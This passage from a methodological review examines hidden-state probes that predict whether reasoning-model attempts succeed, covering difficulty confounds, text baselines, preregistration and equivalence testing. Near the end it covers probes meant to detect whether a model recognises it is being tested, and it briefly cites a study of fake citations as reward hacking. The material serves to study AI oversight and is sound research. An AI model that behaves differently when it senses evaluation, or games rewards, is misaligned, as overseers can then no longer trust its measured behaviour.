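Two studies of reasoning traces show how to build such detectors for other tasks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each sentence gives an answer as its conclusion, and ignores sentences that only list or tentatively consider one. The researchers compared the detector with human labels, then recalculated their scores for twelve models using only the text before any answer. Rank correlations with the original scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

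*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the first point where a trace states the correct answer. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program searches the trace for the number. For other tasks, a language model identifies this point, and the researchers checked 50 examples from each dataset by hand. On logic grids, the method also tracks each cell separately, because an answer can appear bit by bit.

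A probe study must detect stated wrong answers as well as stated right ones. If it removes only attempts that have stated the correct answer, the filter depends on the label and can create a difference between the attempts that remain.

A window that doesn't contain an answer can still end just before one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether hidden states at such points reflect the model's final answer or only the words it is about to write. They used puzzles with several named candidates and kept only attempts that ended correctly. They looked at the token just before an attempt first named a wrong candidate, if it had not yet named the right one. At that token, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

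For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer only 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the next name. The model, task and type of probe had all changed, so Han and colleagues couldn't identify the reason for the reversal. Their control fits probes for both targets at the same position, so it is useful whatever the result.

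Kirin's data suggest that the same-puzzle result doesn't come from an answer that is about to appear. On the first set of puzzles, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option each attempt would choose. On wrong attempts, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option actually chosen only 17.4% of the time. When two attempts at a puzzle ended in different options, the probe matched each attempt's choice 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance (50%). After 48 tokens, the hidden states contained information about the correct option but little about which option the attempt would choose.

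### Text readers of the same tokens

The remaining control is a classifier that reads the same text as the probe but has no access to hidden states. Kirin tried a word-based TF-IDF classifier and two fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each read the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The table gives their within-puzzle AUROCs on the second set.

| Predictor | 73 held-out pairs | All 237 pairs |
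|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.740 | 0.709 |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.759 |
| DeBERTa | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.616 | 0.643 |

Kirin trained the probe slightly differently for the comparison with the fine-tuned models over all pairs, and the probe scored 0.738, the same as DeBERTa. So word frequencies and one of the two fine-tuned models do as well as the hidden states. If Kirin had tested only Qwen, the probe would have appeared to have a clear advantage of 0.095 (interval 0.019 to 0.170).

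A text reader's failure is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the information. DeBERTa's results, for example, were fragile. In comparisons across the first set of puzzles, it scored 0.770 under the original labels. Kirin then relabeled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe rose from 0.758 to 0.777. In comparisons within puzzles from that set, the probe led DeBERTa by 0.096 over all pairs, but DeBERTa was slightly ahead on the 57 held-out pairs.

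The text classifier needs the same tokens, labels and data split as the probe, and a similar amount of tuning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model's decisions about whether to act. It compares a probe on hidden states after reasoning with a TF-IDF classifier given only the input, so the probe's large lead could come from words in the reasoning. Kazei treats a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both a constant guess and a classifier on the prompt text. For claims about an attempt, that classifier should also be given the text of the attempt.

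Probes on hidden states sometimes do better in a fair comparison. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained both kinds of classifier on the same passages to identify the type of reasoning step. The probe did better overall for all three models, but not at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, which models describe in stock phrases. Predicting whether an answer is right is a different task, however. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible answer match or beat probes. They also found that approximate rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a probe signal that persists in tests on new data.

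### What "internal" can mean

Because a model computes its hidden states from the text, "internal" can't mean information that even a perfect reader of that text would miss.

The word can still mean that the model has computed something and put it in a form that is easy to extract. For example, Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Word overlap reached 0.76, and a classifier on a separate text encoder reached 0.64.

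The premises and the conclusion determine whether the conclusion follows, so the text already contained the answer, but the model had computed something from it that the simple text baselines had not. The information wasn't specific to that model, since a probe on a different one reached 0.99 on the same questions. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word was enough to reach 0.89, so most of the information was also available without access to the hidden layers.

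On Kirin's second set of puzzles, hidden states don't have even this advantage, because word frequencies predict the outcome just as well. The probe's 74% is still evidence that the first 48 tokens contain information about how the attempt will end, but it gives no reason to prefer hidden states to the text for predicting the outcome.

"Internal" can also mean that the model uses the information, which neither a probe nor a text reader can establish. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's behavior changes. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to push the hidden states, some based on older probes, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. Some of those tests covered only six tasks, and none used the direction found by the 48-token probe.

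## Fixing the analysis before seeing the outcomes

Researchers can run every control described so far and still mislead readers if they choose which analysis to report after seeing the results. The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, design and analysis before the study begins and later report any departure from the plan.

### How the choices multiply

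A probe can read any layer of a model and any stretch of a trace. Kazei tried 29 layers, and Bulut tested ten token positions. A study that combined those options with three ways of weighting the within-problem AUROC would have 29 × 10 × 3 = 870 possible headline results, and the choice of baseline and classifier would add more.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that behavioral experiments on language models are unusually exposed to this problem because they are cheap to run and have no standard design. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but the expense of recruiting participants limits how many variations researchers try. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and scoring rules are fixed. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards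 it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Probe studies are in a similar position, because refitting a small classifier to stored hidden states takes very little compute.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that one such choice, the wording of the prompts used to build a probe, can reverse a result. The study examines probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, which researchers build by comparing hidden states on prompts that announce a test with hidden states on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote 36 pairs of these framings around identical task text and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher free to choose the wording could therefore conclude either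 that larger models score higher or that they score lower.

Small technical details can also affect scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure that all fit its description but differed in things like line endings and which layers counted. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, roughly ten times the share from differences between the models.

### The best of twenty useless probes

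The effect of picking the best result is easy to calculate. If a probe's scores have no relation to the outcomes, its AUROC averages 0.5, but any one test will land above or below that. For *R* right and *W* wrong attempts, all independent and without ties, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R+W+1}{12\,R\,W}}.$$

With 30 right and 30 wrong attempts, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is about 0.075. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 20 useless probes has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.075, or about 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

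| Useless probes tried | Expected best AUROC, 30 right and 30 wrong | Expected best AUROC, 300 right and 300 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

A single useless probe scores above 0.624 about one time in twenty. With 20 useless probes, the chance that at least one scores that high is 64%.

Neighboring layers in a real model have similar hidden states, so 20 layers give fewer than 20 independent chances at a high score, and the expected best score is lower than in the table. When Noël reanalysed 15 models from another study, picking the best layer was equivalent to picking the best of 4 to about 45 independent layers.

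A study can measure this effect by repeating its whole selection procedure with meaningless labels. Noël did this for a published set of test-awareness probes by randomly flipping the sign of each example's contribution. The resulting directions contained no information about testing, yet their best layers reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Selection only partly explains these high scores, because the two classes in the test set also differ in style, and a simple word-based classifier separates them with an AUROC of 0.993.

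Picking the best layer does not inflate the reported score if the layer is chosen using only training problems and the score is computed on other problems. The score is inflated when the same attempts are used both to choose the probe and to evaluate it.

### What a plan should settle

Preregistration began with clinical trials and spread to psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In a 2015 project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because preregistration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also study different questions.

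The practice is newer in machine learning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major conferences that accepted only preregistered work. It also notes that researchers can preregister the procedure for choosing settings instead of the settings themselves. This suits probes because nobody knows the best layer in advance. For example, researchers might plan to use the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training problems.

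For a correctness probe, the plan should cover at least these decisions:

| Decision | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the probe should detect a hard problem, a failing attempt or a wrong answer |
| Outcome label | How to mark attempts, including unfinished ones and those that give several answers |
| Baseline features | Every feature the baseline uses, and how much tuning it gets |
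| Window | The tokens and layers the probe reads, or a rule for choosing them without test data |
| Model class | The type of classifier for both the probe and the baseline |
| Folds | The actual assignment of problems to folds, saved as a file |
| Weighting | How to average within-problem AUROCs |
| Minimum counts | The fewest wrong attempts or mixed problems needed to run the test |
| Success criterion | The result that would support the claim, such as an interval that excludes zero |
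| Negligible margin | The size below which an effect would be too small to matter |

Vaccaro's template adds the exact model version, the prompts word for word, and a history of pilot tests. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the researcher may have picked the one that gave the expected result.

Minimum counts prevent a study from drawing conclusions from a handful of failures. Kirin required at least 30 wrong answers in the held-out data. By the formula above, 30 wrong answers leave a standard error of at least 0.053, however many right answers there are. An early GSM8K test had only 21 wrong answers, so Kirin ran a larger test on 2,000 other problems, which gave 85.

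A preregistered selection rule can also fail. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) planned to choose the layer where a linear probe best fitted the data. But each hidden state had 4,096 numbers and the dataset had only 26 points, so the probe fitted perfectly at every layer and its fit gave no basis for choosing one. A small pilot test would have exposed the problem before registration.

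Researchers are most tempted to revise the success criterion. Noël tested whether a wording's apparent trend with model size held up on separate halves of the test items. The original rule required the trend's direction to agree between halves at least 75% of the time, but it agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then changed the rule to require 90% agreement among the quarter of wordings with the steepest trends, where agreement was 97.8%, and this reversed the verdict. The new rule sounds reasonable, since a nearly flat trend has no clear direction. Noël later recognised that the new threshold was set after seeing the result, disclosed this, and stopped using the new rule for the verdict.

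### Bulut's confirmatory test

Bulut provides the most direct example of a preregistered test against a question-only baseline. Before seeing any outcomes, Bulut divided 89 problems into 54 for training, 18 for validation and 17 for testing. Two small models attempted each problem. The plan fixed the baseline features, the classifier, the outcomes and the success criterion, and it allowed only one evaluation on the test problems.

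Bulut tested whether the first 512 tokens of an attempt help predict the outcome beyond what a question-only baseline can predict. Fifteen numbers summarised those tokens. Some measured how uncertain the model was about each next token, and others how much its predictions or hidden states changed from token to token. Bulut trained one logistic regression on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the fifteen summaries. The summaries would count as useful if the 95% interval for the increase in AUROC excluded zero.

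| Outcome | Test cases | Baseline | With early signals | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long attempt succeeds | 33 | 0.83 | 0.85 | +0.026 (−0.054 to +0.167) |
| The model can reliably solve the problem from scratch | 25 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033) |

Neither outcome met the criterion. One might expect the drop in the second row from adding uninformative features to a classifier with little training data. Bulut had also planned to predict when in an attempt a solution came within reach, but did not fit a model because the test data had only four usable events, fewer than the planned minimum.

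Afterwards, Bulut repeated the test with other windows and labeled these results post hoc. For predicting whether the long attempt would succeed, the change in AUROC was −0.083 at 128 tokens, +0.092 at 256, −0.125 at 1,024 and −0.133 at 2,048. No interval excluded zero. A researcher who chose the window after seeing these numbers could have reported the gain at 256 tokens, which is three and a half times the registered gain. The later windows cover fewer cases, only 13 at 2,048 tokens, because they leave out attempts that had already ended.

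The planned test found no gain, but it can't rule one out. Its 33 cases come from 17 problems, and the upper limit of +0.167 would raise the baseline's 0.83 to nearly 1. The data are therefore compatible with early signals that make prediction slightly worse, leave it unchanged or make it almost perfect. The fifteen summaries also discard most of what the hidden states contain, so a probe on the full vectors might have done better. Bulut describes the results as "absences of detected gain, not demonstrations of equivalence" and notes that the plan didn't define how small an effect would count as negligible.

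### Showing that an effect is negligible

To show that hidden states add nothing useful, a study has to rule out every gain large enough to matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. A small test can miss a real difference, so failing to detect one does not show that the two models are equivalent.

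The standard method for testing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researchers choose a margin *m* in advance. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect of +*m* or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an effect of −*m* or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in its own direction.

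*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this method to compare a linear probe with a small neural network probe. It averages the difference between their scores over ten models and requires the 90% interval to lie within ±0.03. The margin is twice 0.015, the study's tolerance for differences among the best three layers, so it is based on variation between layers rather than on how large a difference would matter to someone using the probe.

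Showing equivalence would take far more data than Bulut had. Suppose the margin is 0.05, the figure Subhnil and colleagues used as their minimum lead, and the true gain is zero. For an 80% chance of passing both tests, the standard error has to be about 0.017 (0.05/(1.645 + 1.282)). The width of Bulut's interval implies a standard error of about 0.056. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the test would need about eleven times as many cases, or roughly 360.

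Often only the upper limit matters. If the claim is that hidden states add less than 0.05, it doesn't matter whether they add nothing or make predictions slightly worse. A one-sided test is enough, but the plan should specify one. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of what can be learned about names from small models' hidden states, replaced TOST with a one-sided test of this kind before taking the measurements.

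A margin is also useful when an effect is clearly real. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline built from the models' outputs. On two tasks, the AUROC rose by 0.0016 and 0.0289 for a Qwen model, and by 0.0040 and 0.0596 for a Llama model. All four intervals lie above zero, but only the interval for the 0.0596 gain lies entirely above 0.02, the study's stricter threshold. The two smallest gains come from a task where the baseline AUROC was already close to 1, which left little room for improvement.

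Researchers sometimes add a margin after seeing the data. *PRISM* (2026) did so at a reviewer's suggestion and labeled the analysis exploratory, even though all five of its intervals fell inside the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin its data would satisfy and calls it an exclusion bound. Readers can use this bound to see which effects the data rule out and decide whether the remaining ones matter. The bound in one of the paper's replications was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive. Bulut's main test could be reported the same way, but its bound would also be too wide to be useful.

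### Where researchers keep the plan

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration as a time-stamped entry on a public platform. Several probe studies use the word for something less formal.

Bulut kept the plan as dated amendments in the study's own code repository. The amendments record failures as well as successes. For example, when a pilot check that required agreement in all eight cases got seven, Bulut recorded a failure instead of relaxing the rule. But Bulut controls the repository and can set commit dates, so readers mostly have to trust that the plan came before the results.

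*Before the Word* recorded its analysis plan in an internal document with a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash can show that nobody has changed the document since its author computed the hash, but not when that was, unless the author also published the hash at the time. The paper states that its plan was not in an outside registry, and it lists its departures from the plan. The researchers had to change one comparison because a group was too small, and they did so after learning the group sizes but before measuring anything.

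Kirin sealed its analysis code, which leaves less room for interpretation than a plan in words. But the code did not specify how to break ties between folds, and whether one interval excluded zero depended on that choice. For another comparison, the sealed code mistakenly sorted two sets of bootstrap results before pairing them. This made the interval for the difference between two models too narrow, at −0.191 to −0.104 instead of −0.269 to −0.023. Kirin reports the corrected result and discloses the original. A plan should allow such corrections as long as the researchers disclose them, because following the sealed code exactly would have preserved the error.

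Registering an analysis plan with an outside registry gives it a date that the authors can't change. Before querying any model for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered four experiments with the Open Science Framework, a public research platform. The registration included a hash of the 900 test questions. When 45 court opinions turned out to be too recent for the comparison, Naboulsi replaced them under a procedure the plan allowed and kept the original file so that readers could compare the two versions.

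One of the four experiments used a probe, and the plan specified in advance that a score near chance would mean the probe had failed to transfer between tasks, not that the hidden states lacked the information. This prevents a null result from being treated as proof of absence, but it also means that the experiment could never provide evidence against a signal, only for one.

A registry can't show that researchers hadn't already run the experiment privately, which is one reason to report pilot tests. Labeling each result also helps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a table that marks every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or an added analysis whose decision rule the researchers wrote down before running it. Readers then don't have to compare the paper with the plan line by line to see which analyses the researchers had committed to in advance.

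### When a plan is worth the trouble

Fixing the analysis in advance matters most when the sample is small, there are many analysis options, and the paper claims to confirm a hypothesis. Most correctness-probe studies with a few dozen wrong attempts fit this description. With tens of thousands of independent attempts, picking the best of 20 probes would inflate the AUROC by less than 0.01, so selection matters little.

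A large sample doesn't help when the options measure different things. Noël's opposing trends were not just noise, because trends estimated on separate halves of the test items had a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. Registering one wording would stop a researcher from picking the most convenient trend, but the result would still apply only to that wording. It is better to plan to test several wordings and report all the results.

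Instead of planning the original study's analysis in advance, researchers can explore freely, freeze the analysis that looks best and run it once on new problems. Noël recommended leaving out the first and last layers, based on the same results that had suggested the idea. A later test on new wordings gave an interval from −0.283 to +0.244 for the change in reliability, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. This kind of replication is easy when a program can generate new problems, as with Kirin's puzzles. It is harder with a small competition set like AIME, and extra attempts at the same problems cannot replace new ones.

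Exploratory work needs no plan if the paper presents it as exploratory. In Bulut's study, the planned tests found no information about individual attempts. Bulut found the weak within-problem signal with a probe added afterwards, with each problem's average hidden state removed. Under a rule against unplanned analyses, this signal would have been missed. The finding now needs a test on new data with the token position fixed in advance, because the clearest result was the highest of ten results.

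### A bad baseline stays bad

Preregistration keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it can't make a poor comparison informative. Kirin specified the analysis for the first puzzle test before generating the data, with token probabilities as the only baseline. This made it less likely that the large gain came from selecting a favorable analysis, but it did not rule out difficulty as the explanation.

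A plan can even make this problem worse if readers treat it as a mark of quality, or if authors keep a weak baseline because they registered it. Authors should report the planned comparison, add the better one, and label it as an addition, as Kirin did.

Reviewing the plan would catch some of these errors earlier. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* points out that people disagree about whether preregistration includes peer review. If it does, a reviewer can ask for a difficulty baseline or several attempts per problem before the researchers collect any data, a check that a time stamp alone doesn't provide.

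## Judging a published probe result

A plan fixed in advance limits what authors can choose after seeing their results, but a reviewer still has to decide what the reported number supports. Five details are usually enough to decide: the number of attempts per problem, the baseline's input, whether the probe's input text already contains an answer, how the authors computed their intervals, and what they fixed beforehand. The table gives the strongest claim that each combination allows.

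| Attempts per problem | The baseline sees | Answer already in the text? | Intervals and plan | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing about the problem | Yes or no | Any | The score ranks attempts at different problems, perhaps only by difficulty |
| One | The problem | No | Problems resampled, analysis fixed | Hidden states improve on this baseline's predictions |
| Several, compared within problems | Nothing further | Yes | Problems resampled, analysis fixed | The probe separates right from wrong answers after the model states them |
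| Several, compared within problems | Nothing further | No | Problems resampled, analysis fixed | The probe detects attempts that will fail |
| Several, compared within problems | The same text as the probe | No | Problems resampled, analysis fixed | Hidden states predict failure better than this text reader |

Several answers within one trace count as several attempts here because they all answer the same problem. If a paper gives no interval, or resamples attempts instead of problems, its claim may not extend beyond the problems tested. If the authors did not set a plan in advance, even a good result needs repeating on new problems. None of the three correctness studies examined next reports such a plan.

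### Answers stated partway through a trace

Zhang and colleagues claim that a model's hidden states show whether the answer it has just stated is right. They tested six reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. The AUROC of over 0.9 that Bulut cites comes from one model on one of these sets, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2025 AIME competition. That test has only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. The other five problems are missing because the model's traces exceeded 30,000 tokens.

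The paper gives no confidence interval for this AUROC. A standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06 if the 104 answers were independent, and about ±0.13 if all the answers to a problem were right or wrong together.

The researchers tested the probes on problems separate from the training problems and used validation data to choose among the 216 settings they tried for each probe. These are useful safeguards, but the researchers did not include a question-only baseline or compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

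A trace may give a wrong answer and then correct it. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for both answers, so difficulty can't explain a difference that such a probe detects between them. These data are therefore better than David's, which have one label per trace, for testing whether a probe tracks correctness.

The pooled AUROC makes little use of this advantage. If the 25 problems contributed equally many answers, at most 4% of the pairs would come from the same trace. Suppose 95% of the answers are right on half of the problems and 15% on the other half, so that 55% are right overall, as in this model's training data. By the ceiling formula derived earlier, a score that depended only on which half a problem was in would reach 0.90. The paper doesn't report how right and wrong answers are spread over the traces, so readers can't tell how close the real data are to this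 example.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right before the model writes it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14% lower near the start of the passage leading to the answer. These figures are hard to interpret because 77% of the model's answers in the training data were right, so always predicting "right" might do about as well as the peak. The earlier text may also already contain the answer, because a model that rechecks its work often states the same answer again. A hidden state early in the second passage can then carry information from the answer at the end of the first. Testing only the first answer in each trace would avoid this problem.

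The paper's best argument that its probe detects more than difficulty is a comparison with an ordinary Llama model that had no training in long reasoning. On the same benchmark, the ordinary model's probe did much worse. If both probes only recognised hard problems, one might expect similar results. However, the gap could also come from the amount of training data. The ordinary model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259.

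Using the probe to stop reasoning early gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers, with similar token use. This doesn't rule out a difficulty confound either, because the fixed number is the same for easy and hard problems. A stopping rule based on difficulty would be a fairer comparison.

The most informative missing test is an AUROC computed within each trace that contains both right and wrong answers. The researchers could run it on their existing traces, which for the MATH test sets contain between 2,460 and 4,089 answers to about 500 problems for each of five models. They could compare the result with a baseline that uses only the answer's position in the trace, since later answers may be right more often. If the probe clearly beat this baseline, that would support their claim even if difficulty accounted for much of the pooled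 figure.

Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem evaluation would "substantially shrink the reported gaps", but ran neither on these data. In a later, related check by Subhnil and colleagues, described above, a probe only slightly outperformed a baseline that used features of the trace's text. That check doesn't test Bulut's prediction, because it concerns final answers and its baseline uses features of the attempt instead of the problem.

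Another finding by Subhnil and colleagues is evidence against the view that the probe detects only difficulty. They sorted wrong attempts by whether the model could still have recovered. A difficulty detector should most reliably flag the attempts at problems the model almost never solved, even from the start. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed about 80% of these at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 47% of the "near misses", in which the model could still sometimes reach the right answer from every point tested.

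The probe may be responding to how unsettled the final answer is. Faulty reference answers could explain part of the pattern, because a model that is consistently right but marked wrong would look both confident and incapable. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, reversed the order of two of the failure types, so the pattern depends partly on the training method.

### The first step of an attempt

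Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim about timing, that a probe can predict failure from the first step of reasoning, and report an AUROC of 0.79. This figure comes from 89 traces by Qwen2.5-3B. They give an interval from 0.634 to 0.840 but don't explain how they computed it. On the same traces, the probe reached 0.80 at the last token. The 0.95 in the abstract comes from a separate test on 200 problems.

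The paper's main control for the early result is a word-based classifier that reads the text of the first step and scores 0.59. The probe scores 0.20 higher, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But the classifier reads only the first step, while the hidden state can also contain information about the problem, so the problem's difficulty could account for the gap. A fair text baseline would read the problem as well. The paper also gives different sample sizes for the two analyses, 89 and 200, so the two scores may not come from the same traces.

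Yuan and colleagues did compare attempts at the same problem, but only with the probe that reads the full trace. They made five attempts at each of 50 problems and reported Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average scores of wrong and right attempts divided by the spread of the scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, *d* converts to an AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

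where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The last column of the table applies this conversion.

| Model | Mixed problems | Cohen's *d* | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives a range for *d* of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match these values. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the within-problem figure of 0.65 is far below the 0.956 on held-out problems. Even 0.65 may partly reflect problem difficulty, because the harder mixed problems would have contributed more of the wrong attempts if the researchers averaged over all right and wrong attempts instead of comparing them problem by problem. The samples are also small, and the negative value for the reasoning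 model could be due to chance.

The full-trace probe reads the last token, which normally comes after the model has stated its answer. The same-problem analysis therefore gives some support to the claim that the probe detects wrong answers once the model has finished, but it doesn't test the claim about the first step.

The appendix lists a limit of 512 new tokens for the reasoning, so the full-trace probe could have succeeded partly by recognising unfinished traces. The paper doesn't report how many traces reached the limit, but it reports no significant difference in length between right and wrong traces. That makes this explanation less likely if the comparison covers whole traces.

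The evidence across models is also weaker than it first appears. The probe scored above 0.9 on five of nine models, but those scores were cross-validated on the 100 training problems and taken from the best-scoring layer. The paper gives held-out scores for five models, and only the 3-billion-parameter model's score is above 0.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on held-out data.

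In one published example, the probe does seem to detect a specific mistake. The model was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week, but it multiplied the daily total by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave the trace an error score of 0.932, even though the problem is easy. A single chosen example can't show how often this happens. To support the early claim, the researchers would need to score the first step of several attempts at the same problem, and use far more than 18 mixed problems.

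### Traces that diverge late

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), Sun, Dong and colleagues found that right and wrong traces differed most clearly near the end. They ran three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with one greedy trace per problem, and asked for numbered steps. They recorded the hidden states just before each step and just before the marker that introduces the final answer.

In the instruction-tuned version, the hidden state moved almost the same distance between the first two steps in right traces (170.1) and wrong ones (169.8). Between the last step and the answer marker, it moved farther in right traces (115.0) than in wrong ones (101.6). A classifier using late-step features reached an AUROC of 0.87 at its best layer and averaged 0.83 across layers, compared with about 0.63 for early features.

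The researchers tested several other explanations. The number of steps alone scored 0.649, and features of the model's token predictions at the step boundaries scored 0.765. The late features averaged 0.852 over three training runs, and still scored 0.847 after the researchers balanced the lengths of right and wrong traces. These controls all measure properties of the attempt, and no baseline uses the problem. The data also has only one trace per problem, so right and wrong attempts at the same problem can't be compared. For both reasons, the result belongs in the first row of the reviewer's table. The reported margin of ±0.039 covers variation between training runs but not the choice of problems.

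The contrast between early and late features is still informative. If the classifier relied on a difficulty signal that stayed equally readable throughout, early features should have worked nearly as well as late ones, so something more predictive becomes available later. It could be a sign of an error, or it could be the answer itself, since a model may finish its calculation before it writes the answer marker. Difficulty may also become easier to read as the model works through a problem.

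Transfer tests suggest that the classifier learned something fairly specific to its training data. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It also fell to 0.60 on GSM8K when the model could choose the format of its solutions. That last test used the same kind of problems as the training data, so a general difficulty detector should have transferred better, unless the change of format altered how the hidden states represent difficulty.

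*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also reports a late difference between right and wrong traces in a reasoning model. It subtracts the average over wrong runs from the average over right runs, so the two averages may cover different problems. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) uses a more suitable design. It aligns traces by how far along they are, then compares successful and unsuccessful traces for the same question at the same stage. Applying this design to the GSM8K result would show how much of the late divergence remains once difficulty is held constant. It is plausible that some would remain, because Zhou and colleagues found that token certainty predicts correctness within problems only late in a trace.

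Sun and colleagues also used their classifier to decide when to intervene. Prompting the model for another step on every trace lowered accuracy by 1.59 percentage points, but prompting it only on the 12% of traces that the classifier flagged raised accuracy by 0.91 points. The selective version corrected 26 wrong traces and made 14 right ones wrong. Flagging traces by the difficulty of the question might have worked about as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

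*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) includes a comparison that partly serves this purpose. The researchers paused a model partway through a problem and had it write a question about its own reasoning. A probe then used the hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the model would answer the problem correctly. The earlier state already contains information about the problem, so it can serve as a baseline for the later one. The probe predicted better from both states than from either alone, which suggests that writing the question makes more information available. That information could still be about difficulty, and the part of the study that describes the probe has no baseline using only the problem.

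### What the published baselines leave out

Bulut correctly states that none of these three papers reports a question-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues compare probes across models and datasets, while Sun and colleagues use baselines that describe the trace.

Yuan and colleagues come closest to controlling for difficulty. One of their comparison methods, self-consistency, measures how well a model's answers agree across five attempts at a problem. Answers tend to agree more on easier problems, so agreement is partly an estimate of difficulty. Self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.823, against 0.953 for the full-trace probe. This gap is better evidence than the text classifier result that the probe detects more than difficulty. However, agreement among five attempts is a noisy measure, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so the probe could still score higher because it estimates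 difficulty better. The model's pass rate on separate attempts would be a more direct comparison.

### Probes that follow the format of the prompt

The same fault can affect any probe whose label coincides with a simpler property of the data. Noël studied one example, the test-awareness (or evaluation-awareness) probe. Researchers often train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, so a probe can succeed by recognising the layout.

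Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two properties independently. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova matched these two groups for length, with 1,076 prompts in each. For a third group, another language model rewrote user requests in benchmark format. The fourth group used opening lines from the dialogue test MuTual. The table shows the share of each group that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

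| Prompts used for training | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test lines | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
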